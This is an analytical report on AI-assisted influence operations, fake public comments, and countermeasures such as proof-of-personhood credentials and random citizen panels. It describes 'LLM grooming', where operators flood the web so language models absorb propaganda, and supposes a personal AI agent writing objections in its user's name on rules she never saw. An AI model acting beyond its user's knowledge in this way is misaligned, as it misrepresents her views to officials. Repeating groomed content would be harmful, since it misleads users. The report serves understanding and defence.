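A fabricated institution can also use the names of real people. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* exposed the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community that claimed to be based in Israel. Its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. The list also included three current and former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had heard of it, according to the council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the site and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One, on migration, appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science.

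The copied work accompanied an invented "sovereignty index" that rated Russia favorably and Western countries poorly. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts promoting the site, and typical posts got few views. Their Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category 3.

Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that clones news sites, relies much more on volume. *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), by Alethea, a company that tracks online manipulation, describes a wave of posts in October 2026 aimed at elections in the United States, Israel and France. More than 50 accounts posing as Israelis and French voters each posted once on X, and over 1,000 other accounts reposted these messages beneath popular posts by politicians, news outlets and sports accounts. Alethea estimates that this produced at least 150,000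 reposts in three days. Few real users responded, and by 10 October X's suspensions had reduced the number of visible reposts to about 38,000.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes accounts, likely from China, that generated comments blaming AI data centres for higher household electricity bills. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), operators also used fabricated Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. OpenAI found no evidence that this activity had spread meaningfully to a wider audience. It calls the data centre debate legitimate. Americans who complain about their electricity bills should not have to prove that they are real people. OpenAI itself needs data centres, so it has an interest in how people see their opponents.

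### A campaign probably run by a democracy

The network of fake Iranians that Citizen Lab calls PRISONBREAK had more than 50 accounts, which urged Iranians to overthrow their government. Its most likely sponsor is an Israeli agency or a contractor working closely with one.

On 23 June 2025, during its 12-day war with Iran, Israel bombed Tehran's Evin Prison, which holds many political prisoners. According to Human Rights Watch, the strikes took place between 11:17 and 12:18 local time. At 12:05, one of the accounts posted a video that appeared to show an explosion at the prison's entrance. The video was AI-generated, but several international news outlets republished it as real before BBC Persian identified it as fake.

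From 12:36 the accounts told residents that the area was safe and that they should go to the prison and free the inmates. One of these posts reached 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes. The others attracted almost no attention, and no crowd came. If the bombing had resumed, the posts could have got someone killed even with a tiny audience. Other posts from the days before the strike, which supposedly showed people shouting slogans from their balconies, got 20,000 to 60,000 views each.

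The accounts also shared a video with forged likenesses of three Iranian singers, who had all been jailed for supporting the protests of 2022 and 2023. The video changed a protest song's lyrics into a direct call for an uprising. It had 466 views when Fittarelli and colleagues wrote about it, but the risk to the singers depends less on the number of views than on whether the authorities who jailed them see it.

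An associated account used an AI-generated female reporter from Iran and openly presented her as AI. As with the Venezuelan avatars, viewers did not know who was behind her, but here a state may have been concealing its role from the people it was trying to influence.

| Campaign | Likely sponsor | Method | Output | Measured reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark | Unidentified group in Russia | Research centre with an invented head and unwitting staff; impersonated officials | Research, fake leaked documents, audio scripts | One reported school event; fact-checks, official denials and a politician's response |
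| Bogus Bylines | Unidentified operator in Iran, apparently commercial | Seven invented journalists | Nearly 100 articles; batches of comments | About a dozen outlets; total readership unknown; little response to comments |
| International Burke Institute | Operators very likely in Russia | Fake institute using real experts' names | Copied articles, a sovereignty index, promotional posts | Few views for typical posts; 10,000–20,000 followers on most Telegram channels |
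| Doppelgänger, October 2026 | Two Russian firms backed by the state | Invented voters and cloned news sites | At least 150,000 reposts | Little authentic engagement |
| PRISONBREAK | Most likely an Israeli agency or contractor | Fake Iranians, AI video, forged news reports | Posts and videos urging Iranians to revolt | Up to 60,000 views for some posts; news outlets republished one video |

### Firms that sell the service

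Several of these campaigns involve companies. The Social Design Agency and Structura run Doppelgänger for the Russian state, and OpenAI thought the Iranian journalists looked like the work of a hired commercial operator. Two Israeli companies, Team Jorge and Archimedes Group, sold covert campaigns to clients around the world and advertised connections to Israeli intelligence. In 2024 OpenAI found another Israeli firm, Stoic, using AI to invent people and write their comments on Instagram, Facebook and X, and Meta banned the firm.

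Hiring a contractor gives a government some distance from the work. The contractor can use the same skills for other clients, including companies that want public support for their own causes. But it may mislead its clients about the results, because a firm that wants its contract renewed has an incentive to report reposts by its own accounts as public enthusiasm. The Russian operatives' inflated reports to their superiors suggest that state employees face similar temptations.

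### The swarm hypothesis

In all these cases, people made the important decisions. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of campaigns in which people would make far fewer of them. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep their identities and memories over time. The agents work towards a common goal while varying their tone and content, adapt to how people respond, operate across platforms and need little human oversight.

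A conventional bot network might post the same slogan in a gardening group and a veterans' group. A swarm could spend months discussing pests in one and pensions in the other, until members of each group began to mention that they no longer trusted the electoral commission. Someone in both groups would think that two unconnected sets of people had reached the same conclusion.

People are right to take agreement among independent observers seriously, which is why faking it could work. Suppose *n* people estimate something, all equally well, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*. Averaging their estimates is then worth as much as averaging this many independent ones:

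effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If one operator writes for fifty personas, *ρ* is close to 1 and they count as about one independent person. By the same formula, if fifty real people read the same planted discussion and the correlation between their errors rises to just 0.2, they count as fewer than five independent people.

Schroeder and colleagues call these harms "conditional claims" and distinguish them from documented trends. Language models can already write tailored text at scale and have changed people's firmly held beliefs in laboratory settings. Nobody has yet documented a full swarm running a political campaign. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a later paper by Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are conducting influence operations at scale.

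The later paper describes four levels. At the first, people use AI to produce content. At the second, they direct a set of distinct synthetic personas. At the third, agents adjust messages and targets with less supervision, and at the fourth they also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. The Burke Institute's promotional posts belong at the first level and the seven Iranian journalists at the second. Doppelgänger's 150,000 reposts do not raise its level, because accounts that repost central messages on a schedule do not remember or adapt.

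The lack of observed swarms is only moderately reassuring. OpenAI finds campaigns that use its own service, but could not see one run on a downloaded model. A swarm that worked well would also be harder to spot than a thousand accounts created on the same day. Still, a large swarm would need accounts and have to talk to people, so it would leave some traces outside the model.

Whether AI agents can sway the public more than earlier campaigns did depends on why those campaigns achieved so little. During the Internet Research Agency's operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the limits of human labour, since people can test only so many messages. If that is right, agents that test messages continuously should do much better. But if the campaign failed because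 most people ignore political messages from strangers, more messages will not help much. A swarm of agents would have to earn people's trust over time, and nobody has shown that it can do so outside an experiment.

### Why people remain useful to a campaign

There is most reason to expect campaigns to combine people and AI in places where models have the least information about local life. Schroeder and colleagues, looking at Mali, Ethiopia and other African countries, argue that such campaigns are likelier than autonomous ones and a more immediate concern. A model can translate and vary a message and keep a persona's details consistent, while a local partner knows which grievance matters in which town and may have a trusted account with years of genuine posts.

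Such a partner is more valuable because models perform worse in many African languages than in English, and even a grammatical sentence can sound foreign or miss a political allusion. Software that checks facts or moderates posts has the same weakness, so speaking a small language offers only limited protection. An operator can hire a speaker to correct the text, and the platform may have nobody who can read it.

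There is already some evidence that adding AI to a human operation helps. The paper cites research by Wack and colleagues on a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, with no detectable loss of credibility in a survey experiment. It also cites tests in which small models on ordinary computers wrote political messages in the voices of different personas. Those tests show that the writing is cheap, but a complete campaign would also require paying for local partners, accounts and efforts to attract attention.

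Better models should reduce the need for translators and account operators, but they will not as easily replace someone the audience already knows. Dark Clark's researchers were useful because they were real people who could interview experts in good faith, and a state that can recruit such people has little reason to replace them with software.

### When a small audience is enough

Low engagement is the most consistent finding in these investigations. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of campaigns, but that whether they influence public opinion is an open question. *Generative Propaganda* found that people used AI to fake events less than researchers had expected, even in the 2024 elections, which many thought deepfakes would disrupt.

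View counts are a sensible measure when a campaign tries to change many people's minds, but they are much less useful when it needs only one person to act. The Peruvian hoax had to convince a few head teachers, and the Iranian journalists had to convince editors. OpenAI found that both countries' attempts to place stories in established outlets appeared to reach a wider audience than their fake social media accounts, even though each placement began with a handful of readers.

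In many African countries, a campaign that reaches only people online can still influence those who are offline. An estimated 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, and radio remained the most widely used source of news across 38 countries surveyed. But journalists, politicians, civil servants and religious leaders are disproportionately online. If a radio host repeats a claim from X, listeners hear it in a familiar voice and can't see that it came from a month-old account whose profile shows no face. They also won't see a correction posted on X. Officials who use social media to gauge public opinion may mistake posts from fifty fabricated personas for the views of the country.

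Some material may be aimed at software rather than human readers. Schroeder and colleagues describe "LLM grooming", in which operators fill the web with text so that language models absorb it in training. Their example is the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of domains that are awkward to use and get few visitors. The mass duplication is hard to explain unless the operators wanted software to find the articles, whereas the low traffic could simply mean that the sites failed. A chatbot can also pick up a false article by searching the web while it answers. Alethea found Doppelgänger's fake articles in Google's index and warned that chatbots, especially Grok, might cite them, but confirming this would require a test showing that chatbots repeat the claims.

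Investigators risk excusing every failure in this way if they treat many views as proof that a campaign is powerful and few views as proof that it is subtle. They can avoid this by asking what had to happen for a particular campaign to succeed. By that standard, the attempt to send crowds to Evin Prison failed, despite 46,000 views. The fake video of the bombing succeeded, at least briefly, because newsrooms ran it.

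### How investigators attribute a campaign to a state

To attribute a campaign to a state, investigators usually have to show that the accounts are connected, identify their operators, and establish that the operators work for a government. Shared behaviour and technical traces can often link the accounts, but the connection to a government is normally the weakest part of the case.

AI companies have an unusual advantage in investigating these campaigns because they can see what operators ask for. The people promoting the Burke Institute wrote to ChatGPT in Russian, hid their location and asked it to remove linguistic clues that they were Russian. But an article on the institute's site called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using a word for traffic light from Russian and other Slavic languages. OpenAI concluded that the accounts "very likely originated in Russia",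 but this does not establish who paid for the campaign. It also found that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute, but could not determine their relationship with the operators.

OpenAI saw evidence connecting the Dark Clark campaign to an organisation called Politology or La Compania, but did not attribute the campaign to it. Reports describe the organisation as a successor to the influence operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. Lautman (2026) adds in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that Russia's foreign intelligence service has reportedly taken control of Prigozhin's network. Each link is plausible, but concluding that Russian intelligence ran Mia Clark would require all of them to be true.

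Alethea attributes the latest Doppelgänger wave to the two Russian firms with high confidence. It could compare the wave with the operation's earlier activity, including a method of hiding reposts that Alethea first documented in 2024. American and European authorities had already imposed sanctions over Doppelgänger, and the US Justice Department had seized some of its web domains.

PRISONBREAK had no such history, so Fittarelli and colleagues used analysis of competing hypotheses. They listed the possible sponsors and marked each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one. Evidence that fits every sponsor equally well does not help choose between them. For example, the accounts' posting hours matched a working day in Israel's time zone, but that zone also covers much of the Middle East and eastern Europe.

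The timing of the prison video was stronger evidence, because it appeared while the bombs were still falling, which suggested advance knowledge. But the account posted it 48 minutes after the first strike, and a video generator can make a short clip in less time. Fittarelli and colleagues concede that a professional team might have made it without advance notice, though they think this less likely. Israel's foreign minister reposted the video, but he could have been fooled, as newsrooms were. The open promotion of friendship with Israel is not decisive either, because Russian operators have posed as Israelis. The case for attributing the operation to Israel depends on all this evidence together, along with months of messages that closely followed Israel's military campaign.

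The researchers rated Israeli responsibility as highly likely, American responsibility as medium-high and that of any other government as low. They assessed how well each explanation fits separately, so the ratings are not probabilities that add up to 100%. They say they cannot attribute the network conclusively.

Journalists with inside sources can sometimes get closer to identifying who funded a campaign. The Israeli newspapers Haaretz and TheMarker investigated Persian-language personas that promoted Reza Pahlavi, the son of Iran's last shah. According to Dawn's *Investigation by Citizen Lab, Israeli press reveals use of fake avatars*, the newspapers cited people with direct knowledge and reported that a private body supported by the Israeli government had funded the campaign. An Israeli legislator trying to hold a minister accountable for the fake personas would find such evidence more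 useful than an analysis of posting hours.

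## Corporate personas and invented constituents

Companies and lobbyists invent people for much the same reasons as states do, but they often target a handful of officials whose job includes listening to the public. Those officials learn what people want from letters, hearings and consultations, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and invites comments before deciding. Astroturfing, or faking grassroots support for a position that an organised interest is paying to promote, can corrupt all three.

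The people who contact officials are already an unrepresentative minority. In a 2025 survey of 1,001 American adults, 22% said they had contacted their member of Congress in the past year. *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (Michael Neblo, 2025) puts the true figure at about one in seven, because people overstate their political activity. Graduates are more likely than others to make contact.

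Because so few people write, a small number of invented constituents can change which side appears to have more support. If 60 residents write to support a rule and 40 write to oppose it, a lobbyist who adds 50 invented opponents makes the supporters appear outnumbered 90 to 60. An official who suspects fraud and ignores all 150 messages also ignores the 100 real residents.

Letters about policy are much easier to fake than requests for help. A caseworker would soon ask an invented tenant with a housing problem for her tenancy agreement, but nobody asks for documents from someone who opposes a tax. *New report* (2025), by mySociety, the British charity whose website forwards messages to representatives, analysed 5,400 messages and separated casework from campaigning.

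Legislators' offices also have little time to check whether messages come from real constituents. The MP for Northampton South wrote in PoliticsHome that he receives more than 500 emails a week, including ones from template campaigns run by charities. Some legislatures use AI to cope with the volume. *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (Wilson 2025) reports that Brazil's Chamber of Deputies invites detailed remarks on draft laws and uses software called Ulysses 6 to group similar arguments. Some drafts attract tens of thousands of remarks, more than staff could read without the software. It can group 10,000 remarks that make the same argument, but it cannot determine from the text alone whether 10,000 people wrote them.

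### The net neutrality comments

The largest known case of invented public comment happened before generative AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and New York Attorney General Letitia James reported in May 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

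Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repealing net neutrality rules. A 19-year-old college student used automated software to submit 7.7 million comments against repeal under made-up names. Investigators could not identify the source of another 1.6 million fake comments against repeal.

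The industry's comments cost about 49 cents each. Its coalition hired lead generators, companies that collect consumers' contact details and sell them to marketers. They were supposed to offer real people rewards, such as gift cards, for commenting. Instead, they copied names and addresses they already had and claimed that the people listed had agreed to comment. One used information stolen in a data breach and posted online, according to Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*. According to internal documents, the aim was to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress.

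Three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million, and three more companies agreed to pay $615,000 in 2023, according to Insurance Journal's *3 Companies Fined for Millions of Fake Comments to FCC* (2023). The broadband companies paid no penalty because investigators found no evidence that they had "direct knowledge of fraud", but James criticised the campaign's organisers for ignoring red flags and hiding the industry's involvement. Sponsors who buy comments in bulk through contractors have good reason not to ask how the contractors got them, and may never find out.

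The fake comments probably did not change the outcome. Those for keeping the rules outnumbered those for repealing them by about 800,000, and the FCC repealed the rules anyway. The clearer harm was that the roughly four million other comments made up less than a fifth of the docket.

Kreps and Kriner, the political scientists who ran the legislator experiment, wrote for Brookings that only 6% of the comments were unique and that seven texts accounted for 38% of them. They say this repetition let the government foil the attempt. That seems to overstate the government's success, since the repeal went ahead and the full count of fakes came more than three years later. Repetition is also weak evidence of fraud, because real people send form letters. But it gave investigators a starting point, and a campaign with a language model could have made every comment different.

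### The CiviClick campaign in Southern California

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 to reject two rules on gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have charged fees on new gas appliances and set rising sales targets for electric ones. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

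Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology, reports that the emails came through CiviClick, a company that calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick and did not answer questions about who paid. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules.

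One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Several emails supposedly from different people came from the same CiviClick address. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, the agency contacted 172 of the named senders. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent the emails and three said they knew nothing about them.

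The agency reasonably called this check inconclusive. The share of false letters in the sample could be anywhere from under 2%, if all 167 people who didn't reply had sent theirs, to almost 99%, if none had. Three denials are still a serious warning, though one or two of those three people may have clicked a button months earlier and forgotten.

It is also uncertain whether AI wrote the emails. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes them as at least 20,000 AI-generated comments. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies using AI in this campaign but confirms that the company offers it to clients. He says the firm contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates, which would mean about one message for every 25 people. That is possible, especially if some people wrote more than once. Klink recalled the company telling him, "these are the results that we guarantee."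 Whatever software it uses, a contractor that guarantees a number of messages has an incentive to fill any shortfall, as the lead generators did in 2017.

Agency insiders thought the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink, a consultant who sells campaigns and so has an interest in saying they work, said the emails made "a massive difference". But Klink also counted nearly 40 local governments among the opponents, a federal prosecutor had threatened legal action, and about 250 people joined the board's meeting to argue on both sides. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, so the emails could have been decisive, but nobody has shown that they were.

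In March 2026, California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), a release from the Sierra Club, which had supported the rules. Similar complaints have come from North Carolina, where two county commissioners answered emails sent through CiviClick in support of a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed authors had not sent them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a different firm, Speak4, ran a campaign against air-quality rules, and ten people said they had never sent the comments submitted in their names.

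### Kreps and Kriner's letters to legislators

The California case does not show whether officials can recognise machine-written letters. In a 2020 experiment, Kreps and Kriner sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, or four to five each. Undergraduates wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, and a program alternated between sending these and letters written by GPT-3.

Overall, the machine-written letters received replies about two percentage points less often. Reply rates were level on gun control and health. The machine-written letters did slightly better on education, though the difference could be due to chance, and worse on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, but by only about four points.

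Some letters contained errors that revealed they were machine-written. In one, a writer named Rebecca Johnson described herself as a single father. GPT-3 also sometimes had trouble keeping a letter's politics consistent, particularly when it argued for conservative positions on gun control. Current models make far fewer such mistakes, but the reply rates for human-written and GPT-3 letters differed by only two points in 2020, so better prose could not raise the rate much. Newer models would help a lobbyist more by adding correct local details and continuing the correspondence after the legislator replies.

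The students' letters did not come from real constituents either, so the experiment compared two kinds of invented constituent. It shows that a machine could pose as a constituent nearly as well as a student could, but not how either would have compared with a resident writing about her own life.

A reply is also a rough measure of whether a legislator's office believed a person wrote the letter. Kreps and Kriner reasonably assumed that a busy legislator would ignore an obviously robotic message, but an aide may send a standard acknowledgement without thinking about who wrote. In a British exercise described in PoliticsHome, 63% of MPs sent a holding reply to a policy question and only 46% sent a substantive one. Neither kind of reply shows that a letter changed a vote. The American legislators also received only a few letters each, so the experiment does not show how they would react to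 a large number.

There seems to be no direct replication with a newer model. In *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025) proposed an extension to study how generative AI changes political attitudes and behaviour more broadly, including what happens once people know that a letter might be machine-written. That awareness may matter more than whether officials can spot the fakes, because a legislator who assumes that half of her mail is artificial may stop reading the genuine letters too.

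### Executive avatars, synthetic models and invented experts

Most corporate synthetic figures are unrelated to public consultation. In May 2025 the payments company Klarna used an AI avatar of its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, to present quarterly results, and Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, used one for his opening remarks on an earnings call. These avatars are the business equivalent of an authorised copy, because investors knew whose words they were hearing and could hold that person responsible for a false number.

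Synthetic performers in advertisements are usually ordinary marketing too, because they are not presented as representing anyone's opinions. An advertisement for the fashion brand Guess in the August 2025 issue of American *Vogue* showed an AI-generated model, with a small note saying so. Human models have good reason to object, and readers may dislike being shown a body that no one has, but these objections are not about political representation.

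An advertiser could put the same performer to political use by dressing her as a nurse and adding one line of script, in which she tells viewers that families in her town cannot afford a new heater. She would then be making a representative claim, in Saward's sense, on behalf of families who had no part in it. Under disclosure laws for synthetic performers, viewers would learn that the nurse is artificial, but not whether any family in the town agrees with her. The same objection applies to human actors, who have played worried citizens in political advertisements for decades, but AI makes it cheap to produce a different one for each town.

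Invented experts are more deceptive because journalists vouch for them. In 2018 the *Chronicle of Higher Education* revealed that Drew Cloud, whom several major American news outlets had quoted on student debt, did not exist. The company behind a student loan website had made him up and gave interviews in his name by email. Readers took him for an independent authority on student borrowers' problems, but the company had a commercial interest in those borrowers' decisions.

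Language models make such a persona easier to maintain. Reporters often post requests for comment on services that publicists monitor, and a model can answer dozens of them a day on any subject. News sites often link to the company of a person they quote, which helps its website rank higher in search results. In 2025 the British trade publication Press Gazette questioned whether Barbara Santini, a widely quoted psychologist with ties to an online retailer, was real. It could not establish that she was, and several outlets removed her comments.

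An invented psychologist who recommends vitamin D mostly affects consumers, but an invented expert who tells a newspaper what borrowers want, or what a rule would do to small businesses, can affect policy without writing to an official. A legislator may distrust an email from a stranger but accept the same point from a newspaper that appears to have checked it. Reporters can stop much of this by calling the expert and the university or professional body she names, though voice cloning now makes the call to the expert less useful.

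### When a citizen's own agent writes

Real people can also send letters they did not write. Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse carry out tasks for their users. Fortune reported in December 2026 that Dots can send email from accounts the user connects. According to Keeping Pace, a newsletter from the POPVOX Foundation, agents increasingly contact officials and track legislation for people.

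People have long had help with writing, and there is nothing sinister about it. Tax Research UK (2025), a British blog, created a ChatGPT prompt that turns its posts into letters to the blogger's MP. The blogger had already written down his opinion, so the software only changed the format. An analysis for the California State Assembly notes that AI can be especially valuable to people who face barriers to taking part, including people with disabilities. Someone who struggles to write formal English has as much right to complain about a bus route as someone who writes it easily.

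It is harder to say how an official should treat a letter that an AI agent decided to write. A woman might tell her agent to oppose anything that would raise her heating bill. Six months later, the agent finds a proposed rule on furnaces, decides it would raise her bill, and emails the agency an objection in her name. She exists and gave permission, so the letter is not a fabrication. But she has never heard of the rule, and might support it if she knew it would improve her son's asthma.

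A letter written by a constituent's AI agent is some evidence of what she wants, but almost none of how strongly she feels about the rule it addresses. Kreps and Kriner point out that officials have long treated the effort of writing as a sign that an issue matters to people. An agent removes that effort and may also substitute the model's opinions for hers, as the similar wording of agents' contributions on the debating site Habermolt suggested. If half a district used agents from the same company, a change to the underlying model could change the views expressed in the district's mail even if no constituent's opinion had changed.

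The volume of email could become a problem even if every sender were genuine. If agents for 5% of an MP's 70,000 constituents each sent one email a month, she would receive about 800 more a week. In Northampton South, 500 a week already strain the office.

California has tried to separate people's use of AI agents to participate in government from astroturfing. SB 1159, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, says that AI systems are not "persons" or "members of the public" under the state's laws on public records, open meetings and rulemaking. People may still use AI agents to take part if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person" (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). The law also bans knowingly using AI to make it falsely appear that a real person contacted an agency.

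Allowing personal agents is sensible because it protects the woman with the heating bill while excluding someone whose agent comments on every rule in the state. Agencies will have to work out where ordinary participation ends. The ban on false representation has a larger gap, since it applies only to people who use AI. If CiviClick's denial is accurate, the ban would not cover its campaign, even if every name were stolen. It also would not cover the names that lead generators copied in 2017. Prosecutors would need older laws on fraud or identity theft.

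When a letter might affect a decision, an office can take the simpler step of asking the sender about it. The North Carolina commissioners discovered the problem by replying to emails. Email works less well if an agent also reads the sender's inbox and confirms the letter on her behalf, so a telephone call or an invitation to a hearing would be a better test. The agent could help by stating in the letter whether its user had read it. Constituents also seem to want to deal with a person, since only 21% in Neblo's survey thought that a chatbot on their representative's website would be an effective way to engage.

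### How proof of personhood works

After the CiviClick emails, the South Coast agency considered requiring human verification for every comment, Planning Magazine reported. The simplest version would be a puzzle or a code sent to a phone, but software can solve many puzzles, and a lobbyist can buy phone numbers. A more ambitious option is proof of personhood, a credential showing that an account belongs to a distinct real person, ideally without revealing which one.

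An issuer first checks that someone is a real person who has not already enrolled. The issuer could be a government office that examines a passport, or a company that measures part of the body. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, scans people's irises with a device called the Orb.

The person's phone then creates a long secret number, *s*, which never leaves the phone. It puts the number through a hash function, *H*, a calculation that is easy to perform but practically impossible to reverse, and sends the result to the issuer:

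commitment = H(s)

The issuer adds the commitment to a public list with one entry for each enrolled person. This entry serves as the credential.

When she wants to comment on a proposed rule, her phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the agency verify mathematically that a statement is true without learning anything else. Here the statement is that she knows the secret behind one of the entries on the list. The agency learns that an enrolled person is commenting but not which one.

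To stop her from commenting a thousand times, the phone also sends a tag made from her secret and the number of the consultation:

tag = H(s, consultation number)

The proof shows that she calculated the tag correctly. If she comments twice on the same rule, both comments carry the same tag and the agency can reject the second. Her tag is different for each rule, so nobody can use the tags to connect her comments on heaters with her comments on policing. A well-designed system also ties the proof to the text of her comment, so that someone who intercepts the proof cannot attach it to another comment.

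*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) sets out two requirements for such systems. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and nobody should be able to trace or link a person's activity across services, even if the issuer and the services work together. Mathematics can largely secure the second requirement, but the first depends on the issuer's honesty and competence. An issuer could quietly enrol 10,000 people who do not exist. If an agency accepts credentials from three issuers, one person may also be able to comment three times.

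A credential would have caught the student in 2017, because the student would have needed 7.7 million enrolled people. But the credential would not by itself show that a commenter lives in the area a rule affects. The issuer could also certify the commenter's district, but a small town might have so few enrolled people that an official could guess who she is.

### What proof of personhood would cost

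Identity checks would prevent some people from commenting. Hundreds of millions of people worldwide have no official identity document, and others cannot use an iris scanner or do not own a suitable phone. American agencies generally accept comments from anyone, including residents who are not citizens. An undocumented family living beside a motorway has a strong interest in air-quality rules but good reason not to enrol with a government. Agencies could keep a paper or in-person route open for such people, but would have to watch it for fakes.

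Surveillance is a risk even if the proofs are private, because the issuer has to collect sensitive data to stop anyone enrolling twice. Privacy regulators in Spain and Hong Kong ordered World to stop collecting data in 2024, and a Kenyan court ordered it in 2025 to delete biometric data it had gathered in Kenya. World says it does not keep the iris images, but people cannot replace their irises after a leak. A government that controlled the only credential accepted online could also silence a critic by revoking it.

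People short of money might also rent their credentials to lobbyists. At a hypothetical $10 per rental, the 8.5 million comments that the broadband industry bought for $4.2 million would have cost $85 million and involved millions of accomplices, any of whom might have talked to a reporter. But 20,000 comments would cost only $200,000, which an industry could easily afford to defeat a rule covering ten million appliances. Proof of personhood would therefore be much more effective against a campaign on the scale of 2017's than against one the size of CiviClick's.

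A credential also cannot show that its holder wrote the letter or believes it. A trade group could email its supporters a link that generates a different letter for each of them, and they could sign with valid credentials. Environmental groups use mass campaigns too. Earthjustice's *Tell Bay Area air regulators to protect home appliance rules* asks supporters to write in their own words because officials look closely at such messages, and then suggests sentences to use. Such campaigns are not dishonest, because each signer exists, knows what she is signing and can withdraw it, as she could with a paper petition.

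Polishing such messages may help less than campaigners hope. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) found that a built-in AI writing tool changed the text of petitions but did not help them attract signatures or comments. Petition signers are not officials, but the finding suggests that the number of real people behind a demand matters more than its style.

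### Asking the senders, or choosing the people

An agency that wants to know whether a batch of comments is genuine can contact a random sample of the senders without asking everybody else to enrol in anything. If a share *f* of the comments is fake, the chance that at least one of *n* people who respond will turn out not to have written is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 10% of the comments are fake, 30 responses give a 96% chance of finding at least one. That assumes the people who respond are typical of all the senders, but people whose names a campaign has stolen may answer at a different rate from those who wrote. At the South Coast agency's response rate of about 3%, getting 30 responses would mean contacting roughly 1,000 people, which is manageable for a batch of 20,000. Estimating how many comments are fake takes many more responses. The agency should avoid relying on email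 addresses that the campaign supplied, because a dishonest campaign can answer those emails itself. A letter to the street address would be slower but harder to intercept.

Random citizen panels avoid the problem because the agency chooses whom to ask. It draws names from the electoral roll or a list of addresses, invites those people to hear the evidence, and asks what they think, so a lobbyist gains nothing by inventing 20,000 residents.

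Neblo has spent almost two decades running online meetings of this kind between members of Congress and constituents. In this research, people who had not been politically active prepared, turned up and contributed more than those who already call their representative's office. Among participants, 94% said the meetings were very valuable for democracy. That is impressive given that only 13% of Americans trust Congress, though people who accept an invitation to discuss policy are probably more likely than others to enjoy it.

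The same self-selection limits how well a panel represents the public. A random panel of 150 people would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, but if only one invited person in twenty accepts, the error could be much larger. Organisers can balance a panel by age or education, but not by every attitude that affects whether people accept. They also have to recruit honestly. In 2018 Ireland's Citizens' Assembly lost seven members after the polling company handling recruitment found that a recruiter had signed them up through personal contacts.

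| Check | What it can establish | How a lobbyist might get round it | Who may go unheard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacting a sample of senders | Whether some named people did not write | Supply contact details that the campaign controls | Nobody, unless the agency discards the whole batch |
| Proof of personhood | That each comment comes from a different enrolled person | Rent credentials, or recruit real people to send supplied text | People who cannot or will not enrol |
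| Random citizen panel | What a cross-section of residents thinks after hearing evidence | Influence the briefing material or the choice of speakers | People who decline, and groups too small for the draw to include |

Panels and polls are better than public comments for measuring support for a rule, but worse for finding out what is wrong with it. A panel of 150 residents might not include the one plumber who knows that the required heater will not fit in a standard apartment cupboard. The plumber's comment would be useful even if an AI agent wrote it, because the agency can check the claim by measuring the cupboard. Paying for comments from 20,000 invented plumbers becomes worthwhile when officials start counting comments as if they were votes.

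## Detecting synthetic people and coordinated accounts

A newsroom that receives a video of a minister resigning will want to know whether software generated it and whether the minister said those words. If hundreds of accounts share the video within an hour, the newsroom may also ask whether one operator runs them all. These questions require different detectors, and answering one may help little with the others. For example, the minister may have approved the words in a generated video, and fake accounts can spread a genuine one.

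### What a classifier learns

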